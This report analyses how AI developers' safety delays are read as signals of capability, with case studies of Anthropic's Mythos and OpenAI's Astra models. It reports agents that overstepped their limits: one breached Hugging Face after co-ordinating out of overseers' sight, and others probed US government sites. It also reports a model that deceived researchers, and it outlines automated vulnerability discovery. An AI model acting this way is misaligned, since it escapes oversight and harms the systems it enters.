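# How Investors, Rivals and the Press Read an AI Developer's Caution as a Sign of Capability

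## The claim, step by step, and the ideas it rests on

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks for safety reasons, and its shares opened roughly 7% higher (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026).

Investors usually dislike it when a company postpones its next product. One explanation for the rise is that they took Anthropic's delay as a sign of capability, reasoning that a developer this worried about its next model probably has a strong one coming. If rival developers reason the same way, they may hurry, and the six-week delay would then improve safety less than it seems to, or not at all.

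A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable AI models. Few outsiders can test a model before its developer releases it, so investors, rivals and reporters rely on leaks, hiring, published test scores, and whatever the developer says or declines to do. A capability signal is anything observable from which outsiders infer how powerful a developer's models are, whether or not anyone intended it as a signal. The claim is that a developer's caution is itself a capability signal, and that its effect as a signal works against the purpose of being cautious.

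A cautious decision here means a developer's choice, for stated safety reasons, to withhold, restrict, delay or publicly warn about a model. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) counts a willingness to delay releases, and to abandon projects that fail a high bar of safety, as part of responsible development.

### What outsiders see when a developer holds back

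How much a cautious decision gives away depends on its form.

- A developer can withhold a model altogether. Outsiders learn that the model exists and see whatever test results the developer chooses to publish, but they can check nothing for themselves.
- In a staged release the developer publishes the model in steps, weaker versions first. Anyone can test the weaker versions and extrapolate to the stronger ones, so there is less left to guess.
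- In a restricted release only selected users get the model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software; a programme named Project Glasswing helped defenders patch the affected systems. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, notes that Anthropic published benchmark summaries alongside the warning, so readers learned about the model's performance partly by direct report and only partly by inference.
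- A developer can delay training. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and most compute-intensive stage of building a large model, from November to January, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Here there is no finished model to test. Outsiders see a date move, and what they can infer concerns the developer's expectations and the size of its lead.
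- A public warning need not concern any particular model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued as Anthropic's chief executive that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Outsiders get an argument, and have to judge how much private knowledge lies behind it.

### Talk, cost and proof

A developer that describes its own model as dangerously powerful stands to gain if people believe it is powerful. Economists have fairly well-developed answers to why people should believe such a self-interested claim, most of them from the 1970s and early 1980s.

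Economists use the term "cheap talk" for a statement that the speaker can make without giving anything up and that the listener cannot check. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a doctor who announces, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world." A patient cannot easily verify this, mainly because it is unclear what "best" means. "Our next model is too dangerous for the public" is also cheap talk if nothing backs it up. A developer with a mediocre model could say it just as easily, so a careful listener learns little from it.

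A costly signal is an action that people believe because it would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. The classic treatment, *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), is about employers who can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive the applicant is. In its example, each worker in one group produces 1 and each worker in the other produces 2, regardless of schooling. A level of education *y* costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker *y*/2. The employer believes that anyone with an education level of at least *y\** belongs to the more productive group, pays those people 2, and pays everyone else 1.

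Workers now have no reason to choose any amount of schooling other than zero or exactly *y\**. Less productive workers choose zero if 1 > 2 − *y\**, that is, if *y\** is above 1. More productive workers choose *y\** if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, that is, if *y\** is below 2. At *y\** = 1.5, for example, a more productive worker nets 1.25 by studying, while a less productive one would net 0.5 and does better taking the wage of 1. When *y\** is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the schooling, so the employer's belief proves correct and the employer keeps it.

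This argument depends on schooling being easier for more able people. If it were equally hard for both groups, both would make the same choice, and employers could learn nothing about ability from a diploma. It is not clear that AI developers meet the equivalent condition. A developer that waits mostly gives up sales, and a strong model would have sold better than a weak one, so caution seems most expensive for the developers whose strength it is supposed to reveal. But a lead can reduce the loss, since a six-week delay hurts a developer that is three months ahead less than one that is level with its rivals. Caution might also go with strength for a simpler reason, which has no parallel in the job market. Powerful models can do more damage, so a developer that cares about damage has more reason to hold them back.

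The workers in Spence's model also enter the market rarely and have no reputation to protect. AI developers are few and deal with the same investors and reporters repeatedly. If a developer kept announcing that its models were dangerous and then released unimpressive ones, its audience would stop reading its caution as a sign of capability.

The third possibility is verifiable disclosure, a statement backed by evidence that outsiders can check, so that the speaker can stay silent but cannot lie. Grossman showed that speakers then end up disclosing everything, because listeners assume the worst about anything left unsaid. Suppose a seller has a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples, knows the number, and may print "at least *n*" on the label for any *n* that is true. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would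 have printed seven and got a better price. If there is no label, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even one apple would have said so.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but may not misreport them. The buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. The result requires buyers who can tell that the salesman is withholding something. Outsiders often cannot tell this about an AI developer, because they may not know whether it has finished training a model, so they cannot treat its silence as a bad sign. Once the developer announces that it is withholding a model, outsiders know the model exists, and on this reasoning they should treat missing test scores as poor ones.

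So free and checkable disclosure would make withholding look like weakness, which is the opposite of what the claim requires. But disclosure is rarely free. In 1983 the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia analysed the case of a manager who always knows the company's value but has to pay a cost to disclose it. The cost is usually interpreted as competitive, because whatever informs investors also informs rivals. In the apple example, suppose every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely and a label costs the seller the price of ten apples. A seller with fewer than 20 apples now does better to leave the box blank. Buyers know that blank boxes hold between 0 and 20 apples, so they pay for 10, which is more than such a seller would clear after paying for the label.

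Silence still occurs in this version, but it remains mildly bad news. Silence is compatible with strength only if speaking does more harm to those with more to tell. This happens in Ding's model, where a rival's hurry does more harm to a laboratory with an advanced project, so advanced laboratories withhold dangerous findings more often. Giving safety as the reason for silence may have a similar effect on outsiders. Someone who would otherwise have blamed missing test scores on a poor model now has a second, flattering explanation.

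Real cautious decisions combine talk, cost and evidence. When it announced Mythos, the developer warned of danger, gave up sales, and offered evidence that could be checked by the owners of the vulnerable software.

### The five premises

Stated in full, the claim is a chain.

1. A developer is likelier to make a cautious decision when its model is powerful.
2. Outsiders notice the decision and infer that the model is powerful.
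3. The inference moves money, attention or research effort.
4. That movement speeds up development, so that the capability arrives sooner than it would have after the delay alone.
5. The speed-up exceeds the delay.

Premises 1 to 4 together imply offset, in which part of the delay from caution is lost but the capability still arrives later than it would have with no caution. Reversal, in which the capability arrives earlier, also requires premise 5. People who say that safety warnings "fuel the race" often do not specify which of the two they mean.

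Premise 1 requires caution to be good news about capability in Milgrom's sense, meaning an observation that becomes more probable as the underlying quality rises. Suppose outsiders give a developer a 30% chance of being well ahead, and that a developer well ahead would delay on safety grounds 40% of the time and any other developer 20% of the time. After a delay, Bayes' rule puts the chance that this developer is well ahead at 46%. If both kinds delayed equally often, it would stay at 30%. Ding assumes a version of premise 1, in which dangerous findings can come up in any project but come up more often in advanced ones. This is natural, as Ding says, but it is still an assumption.

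Premise 2 can be false while premise 1 is true, for instance if everyone dismisses the warning as publicity. It can also be true while premise 1 is false, because a mistaken inference affects investment as much as a correct one, at least until people have seen enough disappointing models to correct it.

The word "moves" in premise 3 covers flows that go to different places. Money may go to the cautious developer, as when its shares rise. Research effort mostly moves when a rival sees the cautious decision and speeds up its own work. Milgrom shows that, in a simple market of identical investors, good news about an asset's returns always raises its price. But good news about a model's capability is not quite the same as good news about returns, because a developer that keeps holding back its best models may earn less from them.

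Premise 4 concerns whether the flow increases speed. A higher share price enriches existing shareholders, but it pays for computing power only if the company sells new shares or can borrow more easily.

An example with invented dates shows how much pursuit must speed up development for premises 4 and 5 to hold. A leading developer would reach some capability in week 40 and its nearest rival in week 50. The leader delays by six weeks, to week 46. If the rival is alarmed and saves three weeks, it gets there in week 47, so the capability still first exists in week 46 and premise 4 fails. If the rival saves seven weeks, the capability exists in week 43, and half of the delay has been offset. Reversal would require the capability to exist before week 40, so the rival would have to save more than ten weeks, or new money would have to let the leader recover more than the six it gave up. The further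 ahead the cautious developer is, the harder it is for pursuit alone to cause reversal.

The case against caution should also count only the acceleration that caution adds compared with going ahead as planned. Had the developer gone ahead, rivals would still have learned about the model, and learned more, because anyone can test a released product. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that for a company in Anthropic's position "being ahead also accelerates the field", but a lead has this effect with or without caution.

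A chain of premises like this one is weaker than it feels. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, conditional on the ones before it, gets 41% for offset and 33% for reversal. If they lower premise 5 alone to 20%, reversal drops to 8%. Even reversal would settle only the question of timing, because defenders can use a warning to protect themselves. In Ding's model, a laboratory with no outside reward for warning still lowers the risk of an accident when it warns, despite the pursuit that follows.

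### Claims that sound similar

The most familiar worry about AI races is that competition makes companies less careful about safety. Askell and colleagues argue that safety work takes time and money, and being first to market may be worth a lot, so each company invests less in safety than it would if it had no rivals. They add that this requires at least a moderate advantage to being first. The claim in this report is that caution also increases competition. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, but they can both be true, in which case each effect strengthens the other.

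Published safety research can also give rivals technical methods they can use. Amodei presents this as a benefit, since other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. The signalling claim doesn't depend on rivals learning any methods. In Ding's model, the warning contains no technical instructions or performance figures, but the rival may still speed up solely because of what it infers about the sender's progress. In practice, technical help and signalling are hard to separate, as the Mythos benchmarks show.

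Some people also suspect that safety talk is just marketing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing" in an interview that Ding cites. Quartz wrote that the argument in one of Amodei's essays on AI risk might be sincere, but called the timing "marketing-grade" because Claude received a product update the same day. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have drawn accusations of hype.

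The signalling claim does not depend on who is right about this. Spence remarks that a student who acquires an education "need not think of himself as signaling"; the employer draws the inference anyway. Similarly, a developer can delay a model purely out of fear of what it might do, and investors and rivals can still conclude that the model must be impressive. If anything, sincerity makes the problem worse, because a delay is better evidence of capability when the developer holds back only the models that really frighten it than when it calls every model dangerous.

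## When caution is read as strength and when as weakness

A developer that holds back a model may be unwilling to release it or unable to. In the first case, the model works, but the developer fears what people might do with it or what it might do by itself. In the second, the model has bugs, gives disappointing results, or costs more to run than customers would pay. Outsiders see much the same thing in both cases, because no model appears and the developer gives a reason. A developer could give the same reason in either case, so the reason alone doesn't show which one is true.

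In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quoted one commenter who asked whether other laboratories would start saying "paused for safety reasons" when a training run goes badly. People outside OpenAI would find it hard to tell a safety pause from a failed run. Other commenters suspected that the pause was a fashionable kind of marketing. That suspicion is hard to square with the first, because a pause only works as marketing if most people take it for a sign of strength.

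### The inference in numbers

Whether withholding a model should raise or lower outsiders' opinion of it depends largely on how often developers withhold ordinary models.

Suppose outsiders give a new model a 0.3 chance of being exceptional, meaning clearly ahead of rivals' models. Suppose also that developers withhold exceptional models with probability 0.4 and ordinary ones with probability 0.1. Of every 100 models, developers would withhold 12 of the 30 exceptional ones and 7 of the 70 ordinary ones. So 12 of the 19 withheld models would be exceptional, and news that a developer has withheld its model should raise outsiders' estimate from 0.3 to 0.63.

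Now suppose ordinary models often have bugs, cost too much to run or have to wait for scarce computing power, so developers withhold half of them. Developers now withhold 12 exceptional models and 35 ordinary ones, so withholding a model lowers the belief that it is exceptional to 12 in 47, or 0.26. Nothing about the exceptional models has changed, but withholding is now bad news instead of good because developers withhold ordinary models more often than exceptional ones.

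A stated reason ought to help, since outsiders could then set aside the models that developers held back for bugs or cost. How much it helps depends on honesty. Say developers hold back 10% of ordinary models out of real concern for safety and another 40% for other reasons, and that a share *f* of this second group claims safety anyway. After a safety announcement, the chance that the model is exceptional is

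0.12 / (0.19 + 0.28*f*).

If no developer in trouble falsely claims safety as its reason, the belief after the announcement is again 0.63. If a quarter do, it is 0.46, and if all do, it is 0.26. The announcement leaves the belief unchanged at 0.3 when three quarters do. That break-even share is fairly high, so on these numbers a good deal of dishonesty weakens the signal without reversing it, although a higher rate of ordinary failures would lower the break-even share.

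Nobody outside the companies knows how often developers hold back a model because it is too capable and how often because it is mediocre. Developers rarely announce that they have shelved a mediocre model, so the public record leaves out most of the ordinary cases. The announced cases have few precedents either way. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggested that OpenAI's August slowdown might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over its hacking abilities. With so little evidence, well-informed people can disagree a lot about what a pause means.

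### What tips the reading

Published test results can make it almost irrelevant whether outsiders read caution as strength or weakness. If benchmark scores have already led outsiders to put the probability that a model is exceptional at 0.9, withholding the model moves that probability to 0.97 under the first set of rates and to 0.88 under the second. Anthropic created roughly this situation when it published results alongside its restriction of Claude Mythos Preview, because readers who thought the stated motive was nonsense could still believe the scores.

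When OpenAI slowed work on Astra, the model it later sold as GPT-6 Astra, it said on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its document on severe risks, the "critical" category covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help, as Deutscher (2026) explained in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*. OpenAI said that Astra's performance in preliminary evaluations was strong enough to leave the possibility open, but not that the model had reached that level. Deutscher nevertheless reported that OpenAI's researchers had determined that Astra qualified as a critical risk, which made the model look stronger by presenting a possibility as a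 finding.

OpenAI's reason also made it natural to read its caution as a sign of strength. A mediocre model can have bugs, but it can hardly come near a threshold for autonomous hacking, so few ordinary models could have prompted this announcement unless the tests were poor or the company was lying.

Those who read the August slowdown as a sign of strength were right. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, judged that the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable on most of the benchmarks OpenAI published.

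Even so, many people read the slowdown as weakness, though usually of the company and not of the model. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had just insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on. OpenAI had also given critics a reason for contempt in July, when its agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after co-ordinating on a message board that OpenAI's staff knew nothing about. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called close tracking of what agents do "101 of agent monitoring". On that view, OpenAI had paused to do basic work that was overdue. Astra could still be very powerful, and a pause can raise outsiders' estimate of a model's capability while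 lowering their estimate of how well its maker can control it.

Confirmation from someone with no product to sell should count for more than the developer's own account. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A developer cannot easily arrange such a request for publicity, and a developer with a broken model would gain little from the government's interest in it. But officials may have relied on the company's own test results, and they may worry about any new model from a leading laboratory. The general release followed in July, as reported in Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest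 model yet' after delay* (2026). The description "strongest model yet" proves little by itself, because most new flagship models are their maker's strongest, whether or not anyone delayed them.

Outsiders can use a developer's record to roughly estimate its withholding rates, which they would otherwise have to guess. OpenAI's record is mixed. In July 2025 it postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Altman on the need to review "high-risk areas" and Aidan Clark, a research head at OpenAI, calling the model "phenomenal". OpenAI released it that August in two sizes. The larger performed about as well as o4-mini, a small model that OpenAI was already selling, which made it good for a free download but far from exceptional. Clark had given a reason for the delay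 that has little to do with the model's power, saying, "This one can't be deprecated." Once people have downloaded a model, its maker cannot withdraw it, so even an ordinary model may deserve extra checks.

The most common rival explanation for a developer's caution is cost. Very large models are expensive to serve, and a developer short of computing power may restrict one because it cannot meet demand. This explanation is less damaging than a failed training run, because expensive models are often strong ones. It can also overlap with safety, because safeguards use computing power too. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the inference, or running of models, that it monitored. The company kept many Astra workloads on hold until it could move them to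 more secure systems. A developer in that position cannot yet run the model with the safeguards it considers necessary.

### Google and LaMDA

Google had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out but got little credit for holding it back. It demonstrated LaMDA, a conversational language model, in May 2021. A technical paper in January 2022 described versions with up to 137 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and discussed at length how to stop the model from saying harmful or false things. In August 2022 Google let small groups of Americans try LaMDA in an app with tightly limited tasks. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Google executives had turned down requests from LaMDA's builders for a public release, at least once because the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Two of the builders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left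 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks many reporters and investors had decided that Google was behind. At a staff meeting in December, Google's leaders said that a chatbot that made things up would put the reputation of a company its size at greater risk than a start-up's, but this changed few minds. When Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, a promotional example contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

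Premise 1 arguably held for LaMDA. It was an advanced model for 2021, and Google kept it back partly because it was good enough at conversation to mislead people. Premise 2 mostly failed, since hardly anyone took Google's restraint as a sign of a very powerful model while it lasted. The best-known exception was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in June 2022 that LaMDA was sentient, and most experts rejected the idea. One reason so few people read the restraint this way may be that Google was generally reluctant to turn a research project into a product, but never made a single dramatic decision for outsiders to notice.

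ChatGPT then made the generous explanation harder to believe, because millions of people were soon using a similar system without obvious catastrophe. "Too risky to release" began to sound like an excuse, and outsiders turned to less flattering explanations. A chatbot might undermine search advertising, which earned Google most of its money. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, also told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. And a model that was exceptional in May 2021 was no longer exceptional once a competitor had released one like it. What outsiders infer from caution can therefore change as soon as a rival launches a similar product.

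Google looked weak mainly because outsiders could use ChatGPT and Google had no equivalent, more than because of caution itself. Bard's poor start then seemed to confirm that impression. If Bard had been better than ChatGPT, outsiders might have seen the same two years of restraint as evidence of how much Google had in reserve.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decisions of September 2026 are harder to interpret because the company cited a model's behavior as well as its capabilities.

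On Friday 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Hours later it said it had paused training of its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, described two of the incidents. In one, agents found developer keys to Department of Education data but gathered only public information. In the other, they took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again in future. Condon counted this pause as OpenAI's second in three months.

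The following Monday OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra that it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. It also did poorly on alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as its makers intend, according to Jackson (2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its assigned task.

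The first reports emphasised the model's misbehaviour over its capability. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, Gangwar (2026) reported that the model had tried to deceive researchers, but added that people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026) had a similar emphasis. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) used Jain's phrase in the headline, and its summary mentioned the decision alongside industry leaders' warnings about "ever-more-powerful AI technology".

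Jackson thought that OpenAI deserved "a fair bit of credit" and expected others to dismiss the cancellation as a stunt to excite investors. The timing counts against a stunt, because OpenAI announced the cancellation a day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome. Some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic. Safety talk was also not obviously good for business that month, as Reuters' *AI-linked Asian stocks slump after top lab CEOs call for slowing down* (2026) had reported sharp falls two weeks earlier. In October, Zheng's *OpenAI被曝年化收入不及预期，多只美股半导体股集体下挫* (2026), another report for Yicai, listed the dropped model and a suspension of work involving tool use among OpenAI's troubles, along with revenue well below expectations. Neither Jackson nor Zheng treated the cancellation as evidence that OpenAI had pulled ahead.

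Observers seem right not to have drawn the same conclusion from OpenAI's caution in September as in August. Only a strong model could easily have prompted the reason OpenAI gave in August. Its reason in September was that a model lied and ignored instructions. Weak models can do that too, so the September reason is weaker evidence of capability.

A more persistent agent, however, tries more ways around an obstacle, including forbidden ones, so such misbehaviour may become more common as models improve. According to Jackson, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. If that pattern is general, bad behaviour is itself mild evidence of capability. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite this tendency, so either GPT-6.1 behaved worse or OpenAI had raised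 its standards after the summer's incidents. Outsiders could learn little from either possibility about how far GPT-6.1's abilities had advanced.

A more useful clue is that OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, the product of pretraining. This suggests that the fault lay in the later stages of training, which cost less to repeat. An outsider could reasonably conclude that this version fell short of OpenAI's own standards for release but that the underlying model was strong.

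Rivals might hurry even if they read the episode as weakness. Jackson expected Anthropic might want to exploit the delay, and Google, SpaceXAI and Meta would have huge incentives to "blast through safety concerns" and release their latest models. A race to take advantage of a competitor's weakness could do as much harm as a race to catch up with a feared leader, but it would not support the claim that caution is dangerous because it looks like strength.

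### What silence gives away

A developer might hope to avoid these interpretations by quietly withholding a model. Physicists tried something similar in 1939, when Leo Szilard, who feared a German atomic bomb, urged colleagues in several countries to stop publishing on nuclear fission. French physicists published anyway, but during 1940 the Americans set up a committee to withhold sensitive papers for safety.

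In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered spontaneous fission, in which uranium nuclei split without a neutron striking them. Two years later, while serving as a lieutenant, Flyorov got hold of recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he found no articles on nuclear topics in them, concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that Soviet research resume. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's history site, quotes a recollection by Igor Golovin, an associate of the Soviet project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, that the "complete lack of any American response" to the discovery of spontaneous fission was one reason the Soviets believed the Americans had a bomb project.

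Flyorov noticed the lack of fission papers because he knew how many to expect. Physicists had published around a hundred in 1939, so their absence from the journals was startling. Like Milgrom's sceptical buyer, he could tell that something was missing. He still had to work out whether physicists were "unwilling or unable" to publish, because many had left their usual research for radar and other war work, which would also have reduced the number of papers. Secrecy was the better explanation because the subject had disappeared from the journals, including the work of the people most likely to continue it.

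Flyorov's letter was only one influence on the Soviet government. The Wilson Center, which publishes documents from the period, attributes Stalin's decision to start a small programme in late 1942 and early 1943 both to his scientists and to intelligence reports on the British and American work. Scientific Russia says the authorities recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed his suspicion. His inference was correct, but spies could check it, and it is hard to say how much it would have achieved without them.

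Outsiders can learn more from some AI developers' silence than from others'. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026 and two further models, Sol and Luna, later that month. At that pace, customers and rivals would soon have noticed a missing release, though the *Wall Street Journal* was the first to report that OpenAI was holding GPT-6.1 back. A laboratory that publishes little and releases models at irregular intervals could delay one for months before anyone outside had reason to suspect it.

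## How the press turns a warning into a claim of power

Most outsiders learn of a cautious decision from a news report, as they did when the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1. Even when a developer publishes its own explanation, few people read it. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it also published a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives its length as 244 pages. A rival's researchers may well study such a document, but investors, officials and customers are more likely to read a headline and a few paragraphs that a reporter wrote within hours, so their conclusions depend on what the reporter included.

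Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, describes a cycle in which technical development, media coverage, public perception and regulation influence one another and produce a shared idea of what a technology can do. Thais treats researchers, along with the press, as a major source of hype. That fits the Mythos case, where Anthropic itself made some of the strongest statements.

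### What Anthropic announced

The public first heard of Mythos in March, when Anthropic accidentally made a draft blog post public and Fortune reported on it. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that the draft described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Shares in several security companies fell after Fortune's report.

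In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that only the most skilled people were still better than AI models at spotting weaknesses in software and turning them into attacks. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to offer other "Mythos-class models" widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It would first test new safeguards on a less risky Opus model.

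Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, which they could use to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes). It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

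The main argument for restricting the model was that defenders who got it first could fix some flaws before attackers had anything like it. The same skill helps both groups, and Logan Graham, head of the frontier red team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to have similar models within six to 18 months.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision "largely" to the model's cybersecurity skills. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, did not require the decision, according to a footnote. The *System Card* concludes overall that "catastrophic risks remain low". Anthropic thought the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty. So the stated danger was fairly specific, and it was greatest while the world's software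 remained unpatched.

### The results that came with the warning

Anthropic published a good deal of evidence on the same day. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers looked for unknown flaws. They gave the model a program's source code on an isolated computer and a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, then had another copy of the model discard the trivial findings.

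One search found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver can report which stretches of data have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but did not check the start. An attacker could pick a start so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed. The system would then treat one number as both below one limit and above another, which should have been impossible, and the machine would crash. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000.

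The announcement also featured a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many services use to process video, and a set of Linux kernel flaws that the model had chained together to take full control of a machine. The maintainers had patched all of these. Over 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched, so publishing their details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published cryptographic hashes for some of them. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document, and it changes if the document is altered, so once Anthropic releases the details, readers can confirm that it had them in April.

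Anthropic also compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, its best model until then. The last two rows below are unrelated to hacking and come from the copy of the system card's general results in hugobowne (*Section 6*).

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduce a known flaw from a description | 67% | 83% |
| Working exploits for flaws in Firefox 147 | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
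| Open-source programs fully hijacked, from about 7,000 entry points | 0 | 10 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fix real software bugs | 80.8% | 93.9% |
| USAMO 2026: US mathematical olympiad | 42.3% | 97.6% |

The documents report the model's limits as well as its successes. Carlini and colleagues say that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical in severity and would be hard to exploit, but the shorter announcement left this out. According to the system card, the Firefox test ran without the browser's process sandbox, one of its main defences, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which have since been patched. Outside testers found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But it failed a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

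### What the coverage kept

Axios' headline, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, is accurate and gives the specific reason. The article then said that Anthropic was refusing to release the model publicly until there were safeguards. But Anthropic had said that it did not plan to release this version at all, and that the safeguards were for later models of the same class. Near the end of the article, Graham noted that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Someone who read only the first few paragraphs would have thought that Anthropic was withdrawing a finished product.

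Nolan's headline in Fortune focused on the companies getting access, so it presented the same event as a security project. Other writers reported that Anthropic considered the model "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in its announcement. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* described a model that Anthropic "says is too dangerous to release to the general public". *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, a republished essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie, likewise said the company had decided the model was "too dangerous to release to the public". Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) described Anthropic as warning of a "cybersecurity nightmare". It also reported that Claude models were better than humans at finding and fixing flaws, omitting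 Anthropic's exception for the most skilled humans.

"Too dangerous to release" is a fair summary, since Anthropic did hold the model back, mainly because of what people might do with it. But the phrase leaves out what the danger was and how long it would last, so readers may imagine a bigger one. A model described as dangerous in general sounds powerful in general, whereas Anthropic had rated most of the catastrophic risks it assessed as low. The phrase also sounds permanent, but about two months later, in June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, on general sale.

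Press reports also gave numbers without their context. Axios reported that Mythos reproduced vulnerabilities and built working demonstrations on the first attempt in 83.1% of cases. It did not mention that people had already discovered these vulnerabilities, that the model received a description of each one, or that its predecessor had reached 67%. Even Schneier and Lie, who were careful critics, slightly misstated a figure when they wrote that contractors had agreed with the model's severity ratings 198 times. The contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly on 89% of them, or about 176.

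Some of the inflation came from Anthropic itself. In its announcement, the company referred to "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities, but Graham told Axios that the model could find "tens of thousands". A developer that wants people to repeat its caveats has to state them in interviews as well as in footnotes.

### The decision and the results

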